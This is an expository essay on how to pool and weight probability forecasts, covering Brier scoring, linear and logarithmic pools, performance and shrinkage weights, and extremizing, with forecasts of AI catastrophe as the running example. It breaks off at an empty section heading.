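# Confidence, money and track record as weights for pooling forecasts of AI risk

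## The problem of pooling and the ways to weight forecasts

Pooling combines several people's forecasts of an event into one. It is needed when informed people disagree about a probability and someone else has to act on a single number. Disagreement is extreme about the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, brought together 22 people who disagreed about that chance and asked them all how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or a collapse without recovery) by 2100. The worried participants, all experts in a relevant field, answered 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters (people picked for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), answered 0.12%.

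The plain average of those two figures is about 10%, which gives the two camps equal weight. If the organisers had invited three worried experts for each skeptic, an average over individuals would have been 15%, without anyone changing their mind. Someone who quotes only the superforecasters, on the ground that they have the better record, is also choosing weights, one for them and zero for everyone else. Any single figure for AI risk depends on a choice of this kind, usually an unstated one.

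Discussion does not reliably bring forecasters to agreement, so anyone who wants a single forecast may still have to choose a formula for combining theirs. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the same institute ran in 2022, specialists and superforecasters had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views.

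### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to an event. One outcome can rarely show that a forecast of 30% was wrong, so evaluators score forecasters over many questions. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 30% to an event that then happened scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on that question. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

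Brier scores are reported on two scales, one from 0 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) used the second, adding the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. Some researchers still do this. In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), a review of ways to find skilled forecasters, someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.5. A score of 0.2 easily beats that, but on the 0-to-1 scale it barely beats the 0.25 that the same person would get.

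Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not game. If someone believes the probability is q but reports p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Lower scores are better, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. The standard term for a score with this property is "proper", which Neyman (2024) uses in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis on forming beliefs with limited information.

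The same formula gives only a small penalty for large relative errors about rare events. If the true probability is 5%, a forecaster who says 0.5% is too low by a factor of ten, yet the error adds only 0.045², or about 0.002, to the expected penalty. Luck on a handful of questions can swamp that. A good Brier record on everyday questions may therefore be weak evidence that a forecaster can tell 0.5% from 5%, and much of the dispute about AI is over differences like this. A proper alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Neyman recommends it to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

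Calibration, a separate property, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found a poor match at the top of the scale, where it rained only about half the time after forecasts of 80% or more. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without telling likely events from unlikely ones. In a smaller example of ten forecasts, in which it rained three times, a forecaster who said 30% every time would have had perfect calibration and a score of 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.19, because they separated the wet occasions from the dry ones.

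### Mean, median and logarithmic pool

Two of the three common pooling rules are the linear pool and the median. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities, w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ, where the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, it is the ordinary mean. The median is the middle forecast when the forecasts are sorted by size.

The logarithmic pool takes the weighted average of the forecasters' log odds and converts it back into a probability. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 5% gives odds of 1 to 19, and log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log odds are zero at 50%, about −2.9 at 5% and about −5.3 at 0.5%, and they fall without limit as the probability nears zero. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the m forecasters' odds, which is the m-th root of their product.

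Three forecasts of 0.5%, 5% and 30% have a mean of 11.8% and a median of 5%. Their log odds are −5.29, −2.94 and −0.85, which average −3.03, or 4.6% as a probability. The table lists these results, followed by the results of changing one forecast at a time.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 5%, 30% | 11.8% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 0.005%, 5%, 30% | 11.7% | 5% | 1.0% |
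| 0.5%, 5%, 60% | 21.8% | 5% | 6.8% |

The mean follows the highest estimate because that estimate supplies most of the sum, 30 of the 35.5 points in the first row. If the lowest forecaster became a hundred times more skeptical, the mean would hardly change. On the probability scale, 0.5% and 5% are close together and 30% is far away, whereas on the log-odds scale the two gaps are about equal. When all the forecasts are below 50%, the equally weighted mean is never lower than the geometric mean of the odds, so in most arguments about AI risk, choosing the mean gives the higher number.

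Whether that is a fault depends on why the forecasters differ. Neyman explains the appeal of log odds through Bayes' rule, under which a person's log odds after seeing some evidence equal their earlier log odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. If the forecasters began from the same log odds, averaging their current log odds gives the forecast of someone who also began there and saw evidence of average strength. A very low forecast then counts as a sign of strong evidence against the event and lowers the pooled forecast accordingly.

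The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the opposing case. If one expert has taken everything into account, the others add nothing, and you cannot tell which expert is the good one, then the mean of the probabilities is exactly right. Averaging log odds event by event can also break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must occur, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is less than 100%. One can rescale the figures, but then the probability of an outcome depends on which other questions somebody asked.

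The essay adds that one unreliable source can pull down the average log odds without limit, since log odds have no lower bound. A forecast of exactly zero makes the calculation impossible, and Neyman defines the logarithmic pool only for forecasts above zero. One source's effect on the mean probability is limited, but it can still be large when the event is improbable. Among three forecasters, a single careless forecast of 90% adds 30 percentage points to the mean.

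For AI, the question is whether the camps share an overall view but have different evidence, or hold rival views, one of which is roughly correct. Four months of argument changed few minds, which suggests that at least part of the dispute is of the second kind. This is only weak support for using the mean, since people may also fail to change their minds for worse reasons.

### Five schemes

So far, the forecasters have had equal weights. In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021), a theoretical paper on pooling rules, a weight represents an expert's quality, and the formulas take the weights as given. The choice of weights can change the pooled forecast a great deal. If the 0.5% forecaster has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, the linear pool is 7.3% and the logarithmic pool is 1.9%. If the 30% forecaster has the 0.6 weight instead, the pools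 are 19.1% and 10.4%.

Equal weighting uses only the forecasts themselves. People expect it to work because individual errors point in different directions and partly cancel. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* recounts that the Good Judgment team, which competed in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, began with means and medians for this reason. But errors that all forecasters share do not cancel, and *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* notes that equal weights also let uninformed or malicious forecasters distort the average.

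Confidence weighting asks forecasters how sure or how expert they are and gives more weight to the surer ones. It is easy to apply, works from the first question, before anyone has a track record, and makes sense if people have some idea of how much they know. "Confidence" can mean either self-rated expertise or extremity, which Atanasov and Himmelstein treat separately. Extremity is how close a person's forecasts lie to 0 or 1. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at one in a million is very confident by this second measure but may admit to knowing little about AI. The logarithmic pool gives such a person a large influence even when all forecasters are weighted equally.

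A third scheme weights forecasts by what people will stake on them. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Nobody sets the weights, but a trader who commits more money moves the price further. The hope is that people with private information will trade on it and others will stay out. Neyman also describes wagering mechanisms, in which each expert submits a forecast with a stake, and the organiser redistributes the stakes according to accuracy. The amount a trader can stake partly reflects their track record, because traders who were right before have more money. Atanasov and Himmelstein treat market earnings as the core measure of skill in prediction markets. But wealth from outside the market also gives traders influence, and it doesn't reflect how accurate their past forecasts were.

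Performance weighting gives more weight to forecasters who scored well on earlier questions, or on test questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) discusses such weights, which require scores on similar questions ahead of time. An all-or-nothing version keeps only the top forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that organisers with the resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. The number of questions matters because a short record is mostly luck. Performance weighting assumes that skill persists and that it carries over from the scored questions to the one at issue. For a question about 2100, it depends mostly on the second assumption.

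Extremizing moves a pooled forecast further from some baseline probability. It requires knowing how much of their evidence the forecasters share. If several people hold separate pieces of evidence that all point the same way, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, and an average cannot reflect that. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, argue on these grounds that a weighted average fails to combine the forecasters' information and needs correcting.

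The baseline for extremizing a pooled forecast is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether the forecast moves up or down. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) measures extremity from 50%, while *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) argues that a pooling method should incorporate the event's prior probability. A pooled forecast of 4.6% falls if it is pushed away from 50% but rises if it is pushed away from a prior of 1%.

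Extremizing therefore transforms the pooled forecast, while the other four schemes determine how much each forecaster counts. If two forecasters both answer 5%, any weights that add up to 1 will give a pooled forecast of 5%, and in general a weighted pool stays between the lowest and highest forecasts. An extremized pool can fall outside that range. A single formula can both weight and extremize if the weights may add up to more than 1, but the choice of whom to weight more and the choice of how far to extremize rest on different evidence. A team can also weight by accuracy, pool the log odds and then extremize, but it can't tell from a good result alone which step was responsible.

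### What a fair test requires

Comparing the schemes requires scored outcomes and weights that the researchers fixed before those outcomes were known. In any large group, a few people will look brilliant in hindsight, and so will a scheme that picks them out afterwards. Atanasov and Himmelstein therefore check their markers of skill out of sample, on questions other than those that produced the markers, as well as in sample. The strength of extremizing should also be fixed in advance, because a researcher who tries many strengths and reports the best has fitted the strength to the data.

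The scheme then has to beat a simple average or median of the same forecasts. Beating the typical individual is too easy a test. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports that a linear combination of a group's forecasts usually does that. Neyman, who works on more elaborate rules, says that linear pooling, which includes the simple average, frequently outperforms sophisticated methods because those methods overfit, meaning that they fit chance patterns in past data that don't last.

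Forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fail the first requirement, and if the catastrophe happened, there might be nobody left to score them. Researchers can test the weighting schemes only on questions that have already resolved. Applying the results to AI catastrophe requires a judgment about how similar the questions are, which Brier scores cannot test.

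## Theory: when unequal weights beat a simple average

If you knew how large each forecaster's errors usually are and how much those errors overlap, you could calculate the weights that minimize the pooled error. On average, those weights would never do worse than equal weights. In practice you have to estimate the errors from a limited record, and mistakes in the estimates can increase the pooled error by more than the ideal weights would reduce it.

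### Ideal weights for two forecasters

Bates and Granger derived the ideal weights for a pair of forecasters in 1969. Call the forecasters A and B. Both are unbiased, which means that their errors average zero in the long run. Their errors have variances a² and b² (for an unbiased forecaster, the average squared error) and a correlation of ρ. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the pooled forecast has an error variance of

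V(w) = w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)ρab

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its slope is zero at the lowest point, where A's weight is

w* = (b² − ρab) / (a² + b² − 2ρab)

Suppose A's error variance is 1 and B's is 4. The table shows the ideal weights at three levels of correlation.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on A | Weight on B | Variance, ideal weights | Variance, equal weights |
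|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.875 | 2.00 |

If forecasters A and B make independent errors, B deserves some weight even when B is much less accurate. Equal weights give B too much, and the average is then less accurate than A's forecast alone. A simple average beats A only if B's error variance is less than three times A's.

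At a correlation of 0.5, B's error is A's error plus unrelated noise, so B adds nothing. Above 0.5, B exaggerates A's errors, so the gap between the two forecasts shows which way A is probably wrong. The ideal pool then moves from A's forecast in the direction opposite B's. At a correlation of 0.75, if A says 10 and B says 12, the pooled forecast is 9.5. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, give the general condition that both weights are positive only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 1/2 here.

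If A and B are equally accurate, their ideal weights are equal however correlated their errors are. With more than two forecasters, equal accuracy does not guarantee that equal weights are ideal. Elliott and Liao (2025) show in *Combining Forecasts* that equal weights are ideal only when the sum of a forecaster's error variance and their error covariances with the others is the same for every forecaster.

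Correlated errors matter when forecasters are split into camps. If three worried experts all make the same errors, a skeptic's errors are unrelated to theirs, and each person's error variance is 1, then a simple average of the four forecasts has an error variance of 0.625. Giving the skeptic half the weight and the worried experts a sixth each lowers it to 0.5. Weighting by individual track record would not produce this improvement, because all four people are equally accurate.

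The same algebra applies to probabilities, since the expected Brier score also depends on a squared error. But the forecasts must be unbiased estimates of the true probability. Weights that add up to 1 can't remove a bias that every forecaster shares.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Simple averaging often makes forecasts much more accurate. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces a table of airline forecasts from Bates and Granger's paper, in which two methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188 and their simple average had 150. It is much harder to show that unequal weights improve accuracy further.

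*Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) reviewed more than 200 works and reported that the simple average performed best or almost best in many studies. In one of these, a competition on 1,001 economic series, the simple average did better than the other pooling scheme the organisers tried. Clemen also found that weights usually worked better when researchers ignored the correlations between errors, even though these correlations matter a lot in the theory. Stock and Watson later called the success of simple averages the "forecast combination puzzle", as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts.

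The most relevant economic evidence comes from panels of human experts. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) tests several kinds of weights, including performance weights and estimated ideal weights, on the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Few schemes beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment. More did for inflation, but after allowing for the number of schemes tried, the researchers warned against assuming that the gains would last.

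Unequal weights do sometimes beat a simple average. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights for statistical methods, and two of them beat the simple average. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, describes a later competition in which a system that learned its weights from a large collection of data series came second. A simple average came third on the yearly series. Learned weights can evidently help when there is a lot of data to learn from.

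Claeskens and colleagues explain the puzzle by treating the weight itself as an estimate with an error of its own. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the forecasts, its randomness adds this much to the pooled variance:

(variance of the estimated weight) × (variance of the difference between the two forecasts)

Equal weights also add error, which on the curve V(w) equals the squared distance between the ideal weight w* and ½, multiplied by the same variance of the difference. The estimated weight is therefore more accurate than equal weights only if its standard deviation is smaller than the distance between w* and ½.

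If two forecasts have independent errors with variances of 1 and 4, the ideal weight on the better one is 0.8. That is 0.3 away from an equal weight, so even a rough estimate of it will beat a simple average. If the variances are 1 and 1.2, the ideal weight is 0.545, and the estimate has to be accurate to about 0.045. Even the ideal weights would then reduce the pooled variance only from 0.550 to 0.545. In practice, researchers often fit the weights to the same data as the forecasts, which can bias the pooled forecast even if the individual forecasts are unbiased.

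Claeskens and colleagues checked this with a million simulated runs per setting, estimating the weights from 30 observations. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, the full formula raised the error variance by 3–4% compared with equal weights. A simpler formula that ignored correlation did little harm in most settings. When one forecast was much better, both formulas beat equal weights by up to about 15%.

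This explanation works only if the ideal weights would improve little on the simple average, which Elliott and Liao examined. They used US forecasts of GDP from 1968 to 2019 to form 6,648 groups of three forecasters who had made predictions for more than 40 of the same periods. The simple average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups on data that they had not used to set the weights. The forecasters had similar error variances, and every pair had positively correlated errors, with most of the correlations strong.

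Elliott and Liao also calculate that, under the best conditions, estimating the weights raises the squared error by a fraction (m − 1)/T, where m is the number of forecasters and T is the number of past outcomes. The pair with variances of 1 and 1.2 would therefore need about 120 past outcomes just to match equal weights. For seven forecasters and 100 outcomes, the increase is 6%. When Elliott and Liao drew patterns of correlation at random for seven equally accurate forecasters, nearly all the possible gains from ideal weights were smaller than that. Even with 200 outcomes, 90% of the gains were too small to offset the increase.

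Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, instead attribute the puzzle to the tests used to compare weighting schemes. In one simulation the ideal weight was 0.25, far from equal weighting, yet the usual test detected an improvement over equal weights less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. A finding of "no significant improvement" is therefore poor evidence that equal weights are just as good. They propose fitting the forecasting models and the weights together, which suits statistical models but not people, whose forecasts are already fixed when they are pooled.

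I find it hard to see these as competing accounts of human panels.

When forecasters are about equally good, better weights improve the pooled forecast only slightly, and that improvement is hard to detect and easily lost to errors in estimating the weights.

### How long skill takes to show

On yes-or-no questions, differences in skill emerge slowly. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions and one is truly better by 0.02 in mean Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1. On any single question the difference between their scores depends mostly on luck. Let its standard deviation be 0.15. After n questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.15/√n, and it reaches significance at the usual 5% level when it is 1.96 times as large as that. For a difference of 0.02, this requires

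n = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216 questions

Even 216 questions give only about a 50% chance of a significant result, because luck is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. An 80% chance takes about 440 questions. After 30 questions, the worse forecaster has the better score about 23% of the time. Halving the true gap to 0.01 quadruples all these question counts.

The calculation assumes that the questions are unrelated. Twenty questions about the same election or AI benchmark provide much less information than twenty unrelated ones. However, a forecaster who is probably better can be given somewhat more weight before the difference is statistically significant, as long as the weight reflects how weak the evidence is.

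### Shrinkage and select crowds

Shrinkage moves the estimated weights part of the way back toward equality. For two forecasters, let d be the distance between the ideal weight and ½, and let s be the standard deviation of the estimated weight. If the estimate is right on average and independent of the forecasts, it is best to keep a fraction d²/(d² + s²) of its departure from ½. When s equals d, estimated and equal weights do equally well, and a weight halfway between them halves the excess error of either. Because d is unknown, the pooler has to estimate or guess how much to shrink.

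A pooler can also restrict the weights. *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* (Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, 2012) computed error-minimizing weights for the European Central Bank's survey. According to *Forecast combinations*, it required the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, which rules out the large offsetting weights that the unrestricted formula can produce.

A more drastic restriction is to drop some forecasters and average the rest. Elliott and Liao compared this with other methods in simulations of eight equally accurate forecasters, using 100 past outcomes to set the weights. In the middle column of the table, two forecasters have unrelated errors and the other six make nearly the same errors as one another. In the last column, seven have unrelated errors and the eighth's errors overlap slightly with those of each of the others. The figures are mean squared errors,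 which include variation in the outcome that nobody could have predicted.

| Method | Six near-duplicates | One overlapping forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal weights, if known | 1.500 | 1.143 |
| Simple average | 1.735 | 1.156 |
| Estimated ideal weights | 1.614 | 1.230 |
| Shrinkage toward equality | 1.702 | 1.155 |
| Average of the subset with the best past results | 1.530 | 1.214 |
| Weights from each forecaster's own past error | 1.735 | 1.158 |

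Choosing a subset of forecasters works very well when there is a lot of duplication to remove, but otherwise does worse than the simple average. Shrinkage never does much worse than the simple average, but it achieves little of the large gain possible when duplication is high. Weighting by individual accuracy doesn't help in either case, because the forecasters are equally accurate and differ only in how much they overlap. These cases were deliberately chosen as the least favourable to simple averaging, given equal accuracy and no negative correlations or weights.

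Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) studied select crowds, in which the pooler ranks people by past accuracy and takes a simple average of the few best. *Forecast combinations* reports their argument that the average skill of a crowd sets a floor on how well its pooled forecast can do, which is a reason to leave out weak members. The pooler only chooses who is in the group, so small errors in measuring skill matter only near the cutoff.

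Averaging a small group instead of a large one loses little accuracy when people's errors are correlated. If everyone has an error variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the average of five people has a variance of 0.6 and the average of twenty has 0.525. Adding more people can't bring it below 0.5. At the same correlation, five selected people beat the full twenty if their individual error variances are more than 12.5% lower than the crowd's.

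Selection can also backfire by picking people who think alike. If the five forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and the five are no more accurate than the rest, the variance of their average is 0.84. *Forecast combinations* describes a screen for statistical models that removes those that do worse than a naive benchmark and also excludes pairs with highly correlated errors. A select crowd drawn entirely from one camp on AI risk would also have correlated errors, and a ranking by accuracy alone would not reveal this.

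### What a pooler can guarantee without a track record

Robust aggregation is the study of how well a pooler can do with the forecasts alone, without knowing how the experts' information is related. With no assumptions at all, the results are discouraging. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) give an example in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* that amounts to two experts forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin differ, when each expert has seen only one toss. Each expert says 50% whatever they saw. Together they know the answer, but no formula can recover it from two forecasts of 50%.

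Neyman and Roughgarden therefore assume "projective substitutes", a formal version of diminishing returns in which, roughly, an expert's information is worth less when you already have the others'. They also assume that the experts start from the same prior and update it correctly. They compare a pooled forecast with the forecast of someone who has all the evidence and knows how the pieces are related. Specifically, they measure what share of that person's improvement over the prior, in squared error, the pool is guaranteed to achieve.

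For two experts, the simple average guarantees a share of 0.706, and no other formula based only on the forecasts can guarantee more. For seven experts, it guarantees 0.248, and no such formula can guarantee more than 0.265. Trusting one of the seven at random guarantees 0.143. A pooler who also knows the prior can raise the guarantee for seven experts to 0.314 by extremizing. These are worst-case results, and averaging may do much better in a typical case. They support equal weights for a pooler who cannot tell the experts apart, but they don't show how to use a good track record.

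Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, study how to pool forecasts from two experts. They measure regret, which is how much worse the pool's expected Brier score is than that of someone who has all the evidence and knows exactly how the pieces of evidence are related. The table gives the lowest worst-case regret that a formula can achieve, or a range that contains it.

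| What the pooler assumes about the two experts' evidence | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Independent, given whether the event happens | 0.0225 to 0.0226 |
| Independent, given hidden conditions that make the event more or less likely | 0.0234 to 0.0255 |
| One expert knows everything that the other knows | 0.0225 |
| Nothing | 0.25 |

Chen and colleagues get the upper figures in the first two rows with a formula that pools log odds. The 0.25 in the last row is the regret from ignoring both experts and answering 50% every time, so without any assumption about the evidence, no formula is guaranteed to do better.

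Knowing more about the experts helps only in some of these cases. If one expert knows everything the other knows, and the pooler knows how each expert's forecasts are usually distributed, the regret falls to zero because the pooler can identify and follow the better-informed expert. If the pooler can assume nothing about how the evidence is related, the worst-case regret stays at 0.25 even with this knowledge.

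Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, show how a pooler can beat a simple average by knowing which forecast each expert gives in each situation. Suppose there are three equally likely situations and both experts are perfectly calibrated. One expert says 30% in situations 1 and 2 and 70% in situation 3. The other says 10% in situation 1 and 60% in situations 2 and 3. The event's probability is therefore 10% in situation 1, and it must be 50% in situation 2 for the first expert's 30% to be the average of the two. The forecasts are 30% and 60% only in situation 2, so the right answer is then 50%, while the simple average is 45%. The calculation needs no weights for skill, but it needs a history of comparable cases, such as a hospital's patient records.

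## Theory: when a pooled forecast should be made more extreme

A weighted average can't be more confident than the most confident forecaster in it, but the right pooled forecast sometimes is. Neyman gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias, where every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two forecasters estimate the chance that the coin will land heads tomorrow. Both start at 1/2, and each moves to 2/3 after watching one flip come up heads.

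If they watched the same flip, the right pooled forecast is also 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the right pooled forecast is 3/4. For a coin like this, the chance of heads after h heads in n flips is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The mean, the median and the logarithmic pool all give 2/3 in both cases. Extremizing therefore corrects for forecasters having different evidence, but we can't tell from two forecasts of 2/3 whether they do.

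An average of forecasts can be miscalibrated even when every forecaster is perfectly calibrated. With separate flips, the coin lands heads two times in three when a given forecaster says 2/3, but three times in four when the forecasters' average is 2/3. Satopää and Ungar prove more generally that if calibrated forecasters sometimes disagree, any weighted average that gives weight to at least two of them is miscalibrated and tends to lie too close to the event's overall frequency.

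### Two reasons for extremizing

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two effects that pull an average forecast toward 50%. One is random error. Probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so a forecaster near either end has more room to err toward 50% than away from it.

Suppose three forecasters would all say 5% if they made no mistakes. One errs downward by 1.5 on the log-odds scale and another errs upward by 1.5, so the three forecasts are 1.2%, 5% and 19.1%. The upward error adds 14 percentage points and the downward error removes only 4, which raises the mean to 8.4%. The median and the logarithmic pool, which averages the log odds, both stay at 5%. Baron and colleagues say that errors do not shift the median in this way or, arguably, the average of the log odds.

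The other effect, shown in the coin example, is that forecasters know they have only part of the evidence and sensibly make their forecasts less extreme. The group as a whole has more of the evidence than any one member, so the pooled forecast should be more extreme. This reason applies to the mean, the median and the average of the log odds.

Pooling with the mean therefore requires two corrections, rather than the one required with the median or the log odds. An extremizing factor that suits the mean will usually be too strong for the other two methods.

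### The formula

The simplest way to extremize is to raise the pooled odds to a power a. For a pooled probability p, the result is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

If a is 1, the forecast stays the same. If a is greater than 1, the forecast moves away from 50%, and if a is between 0 and 1, it moves toward 50%. With a = 2, odds of 2 to 1 become 4 to 1, so a forecast of 2/3 becomes 4/5.

The general version has a baseline b, and it multiplies the distance from that baseline in log odds:

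new log odds = log odds of b + a × (log odds of p − log odds of b)

At a baseline of 50%, the log odds of b are zero and the two versions are the same.

Bayes' rule determines the value of a when m forecasters have the same prior and their pieces of evidence are independent given whether the event happens. The correct forecast then adds the strength of all m pieces of evidence to the prior log odds, whereas the logarithmic pool adds only their average. Multiplying the pool's distance from the prior, in log odds, by m gives the sum, so a = m.

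*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) has a coin example that fits this case. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads and give a probability of 2/3 that it is two-headed. If they saw different flips, the correct pooled forecast is 4/5, which a = 2 gives.

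In Neyman's coin example, moving from 2/3 to 3/4 takes a factor of only about 1.6, although those two forecasters also saw separate flips and also began at 1/2. The factor is lower because the second head is partly redundant. All the flips depend on the same unknown bias, so the two forecasters' flips remain related even given tomorrow's result. So even a pooler who knows that nobody shared any observations can't just set a to the number of forecasters.

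### How much to extremize

Satopää and colleagues propose a model in which the overlap between forecasters' information determines how much more extreme the pooled forecast should be. They represent all relevant information as a large pool of tiny particles, some positive and some negative. The event happens if the particles add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of some subset and reports the correct probability given that sum. Forecasters disagree only because they see different subsets.

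The model compares the average forecast with the forecast of someone who has every particle that any forecaster used. It averages the forecasts on the probit scale, which is similar to log odds but based on the normal distribution. The ideal factor is the number that multiplies the average to give the fully informed forecast. It varies from case to case and can be below 1, or even negative when the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of 50%. But Satopää and colleagues prove that it is more likely than not to be above 1 whenever the forecasters use different amounts of information.

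That is a reason to extremize slightly, since a small adjustment is more likely to help than to hurt, but it does not justify a large one. The table shows what their model implies for two forecasters who each use 30% of all the relevant information.

| Share of each forecaster's information that the other also uses | Median ideal factor | Chance that the ideal factor is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 100% |
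| Half | 1.50 | 74% |
| 90% | 1.08 | 60% |

With complete overlap the forecasts are identical and the factor is exactly 1. For a larger group, suppose that each person uses only a small part of the total information and that every pair shares a fraction λ of what they use. The best factor for someone who sees only the forecasts is then about

N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

where N is the number of forecasters. For ten people it is 10 if they share nothing, 1.8 if they share half and 1.1 if they share 90%. Adding people can't raise it above 1/λ.

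This matters for the most common objection to extremizing, that forecasters who read each other share most of their evidence. On a platform that displays the current average, or in a panel that debates for months, each forecast already includes much of what the others know, so extremizing counts the same evidence again. Satopää and colleagues accept this and recommend simple averaging for people who work closely together. They also use overlap in evidence to explain why teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing. Extremizing factors fitted to real tournament forecasts provide a further check.

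The model can also estimate the overlap from the forecasts on a single question, without a track record. It treats similar forecasts as a sign of shared information, and forecasts far from 50% as a sign that the forecasters know a lot. In a small test on 123 geopolitical events, this method had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.132 for the mean.

The method has two weaknesses for AI risk. The model sets the prior at 50%, so a group whose forecasts are all near zero looks well informed, even if the event is just rare and everyone is repeating its base rate. The model also assumes that forecasters are calibrated and differ only in the information they use. That assumption doesn't fit well when two people have heard the same argument about AI but disagree about whether it is good.

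Without an estimate of the overlap, any fixed factor is a compromise, as an example from Neyman and Roughgarden shows. Seven experts each see a number drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Either they all see the same number, which is the quantity to forecast, or they see seven independent numbers, and the quantity is their sum. The average is the correct forecast in the first case, but it has to be multiplied by 7 in the second. The best single factor for a pooler who doesn't know which case applies is 1.75, which achieves 44% of the possible improvement over the prior in both cases.

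Under the broader assumption that information has diminishing returns, the extremizing factor with the best worst-case guarantee approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

### The baseline decides the direction

Many published methods push the pooled forecast toward whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer, in effect using 50% as the baseline. Satopää and Ungar show how this can go wrong. In a region where it rains on 20% of days, forecasters' pooled probability of rain tomorrow is 30%. Their evidence evidently points toward rain, so combining it properly should raise the figure, but pushing it away from 50% lowers it.

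For rare events, the choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of factor. Every calculation in the table starts from a pooled forecast of 5%.

| Baseline | Result with a = 1.5 | Result with a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 10.7% | 21.5% |
| 0.1% | 27.6% | 73.5% |

The last figure is correct under the right assumptions, though it looks absurd. If two people both began at 0.1%, and separate evidence brought each of them to 5%, each found evidence that multiplied the odds by more than 50. Anyone who had both pieces of evidence should think the event likely. The figure is hard to believe in practice because it assumes that the two pieces are independent.

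The baseline to extremize away from depends on the reason for extremizing. Random error pulls the mean toward 50%, because the probability scale ends at 0 and 1. Forecasters who lack each other's evidence stay too close to their prior, whatever it is. When the prior is near 50%, both corrections move the forecast in the same direction. When the event is rare and the pool is above the prior, the corrections conflict, because random error has made the mean too high and the missing evidence has made it too low.

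Pooling with the median or the log odds mostly avoids the first problem. The second remains, and the prior is the right baseline for correcting it. I can't see a good argument for pushing a logarithmic pool away from 50% unless the forecasters started near 50%.

### When a pool should be less extreme

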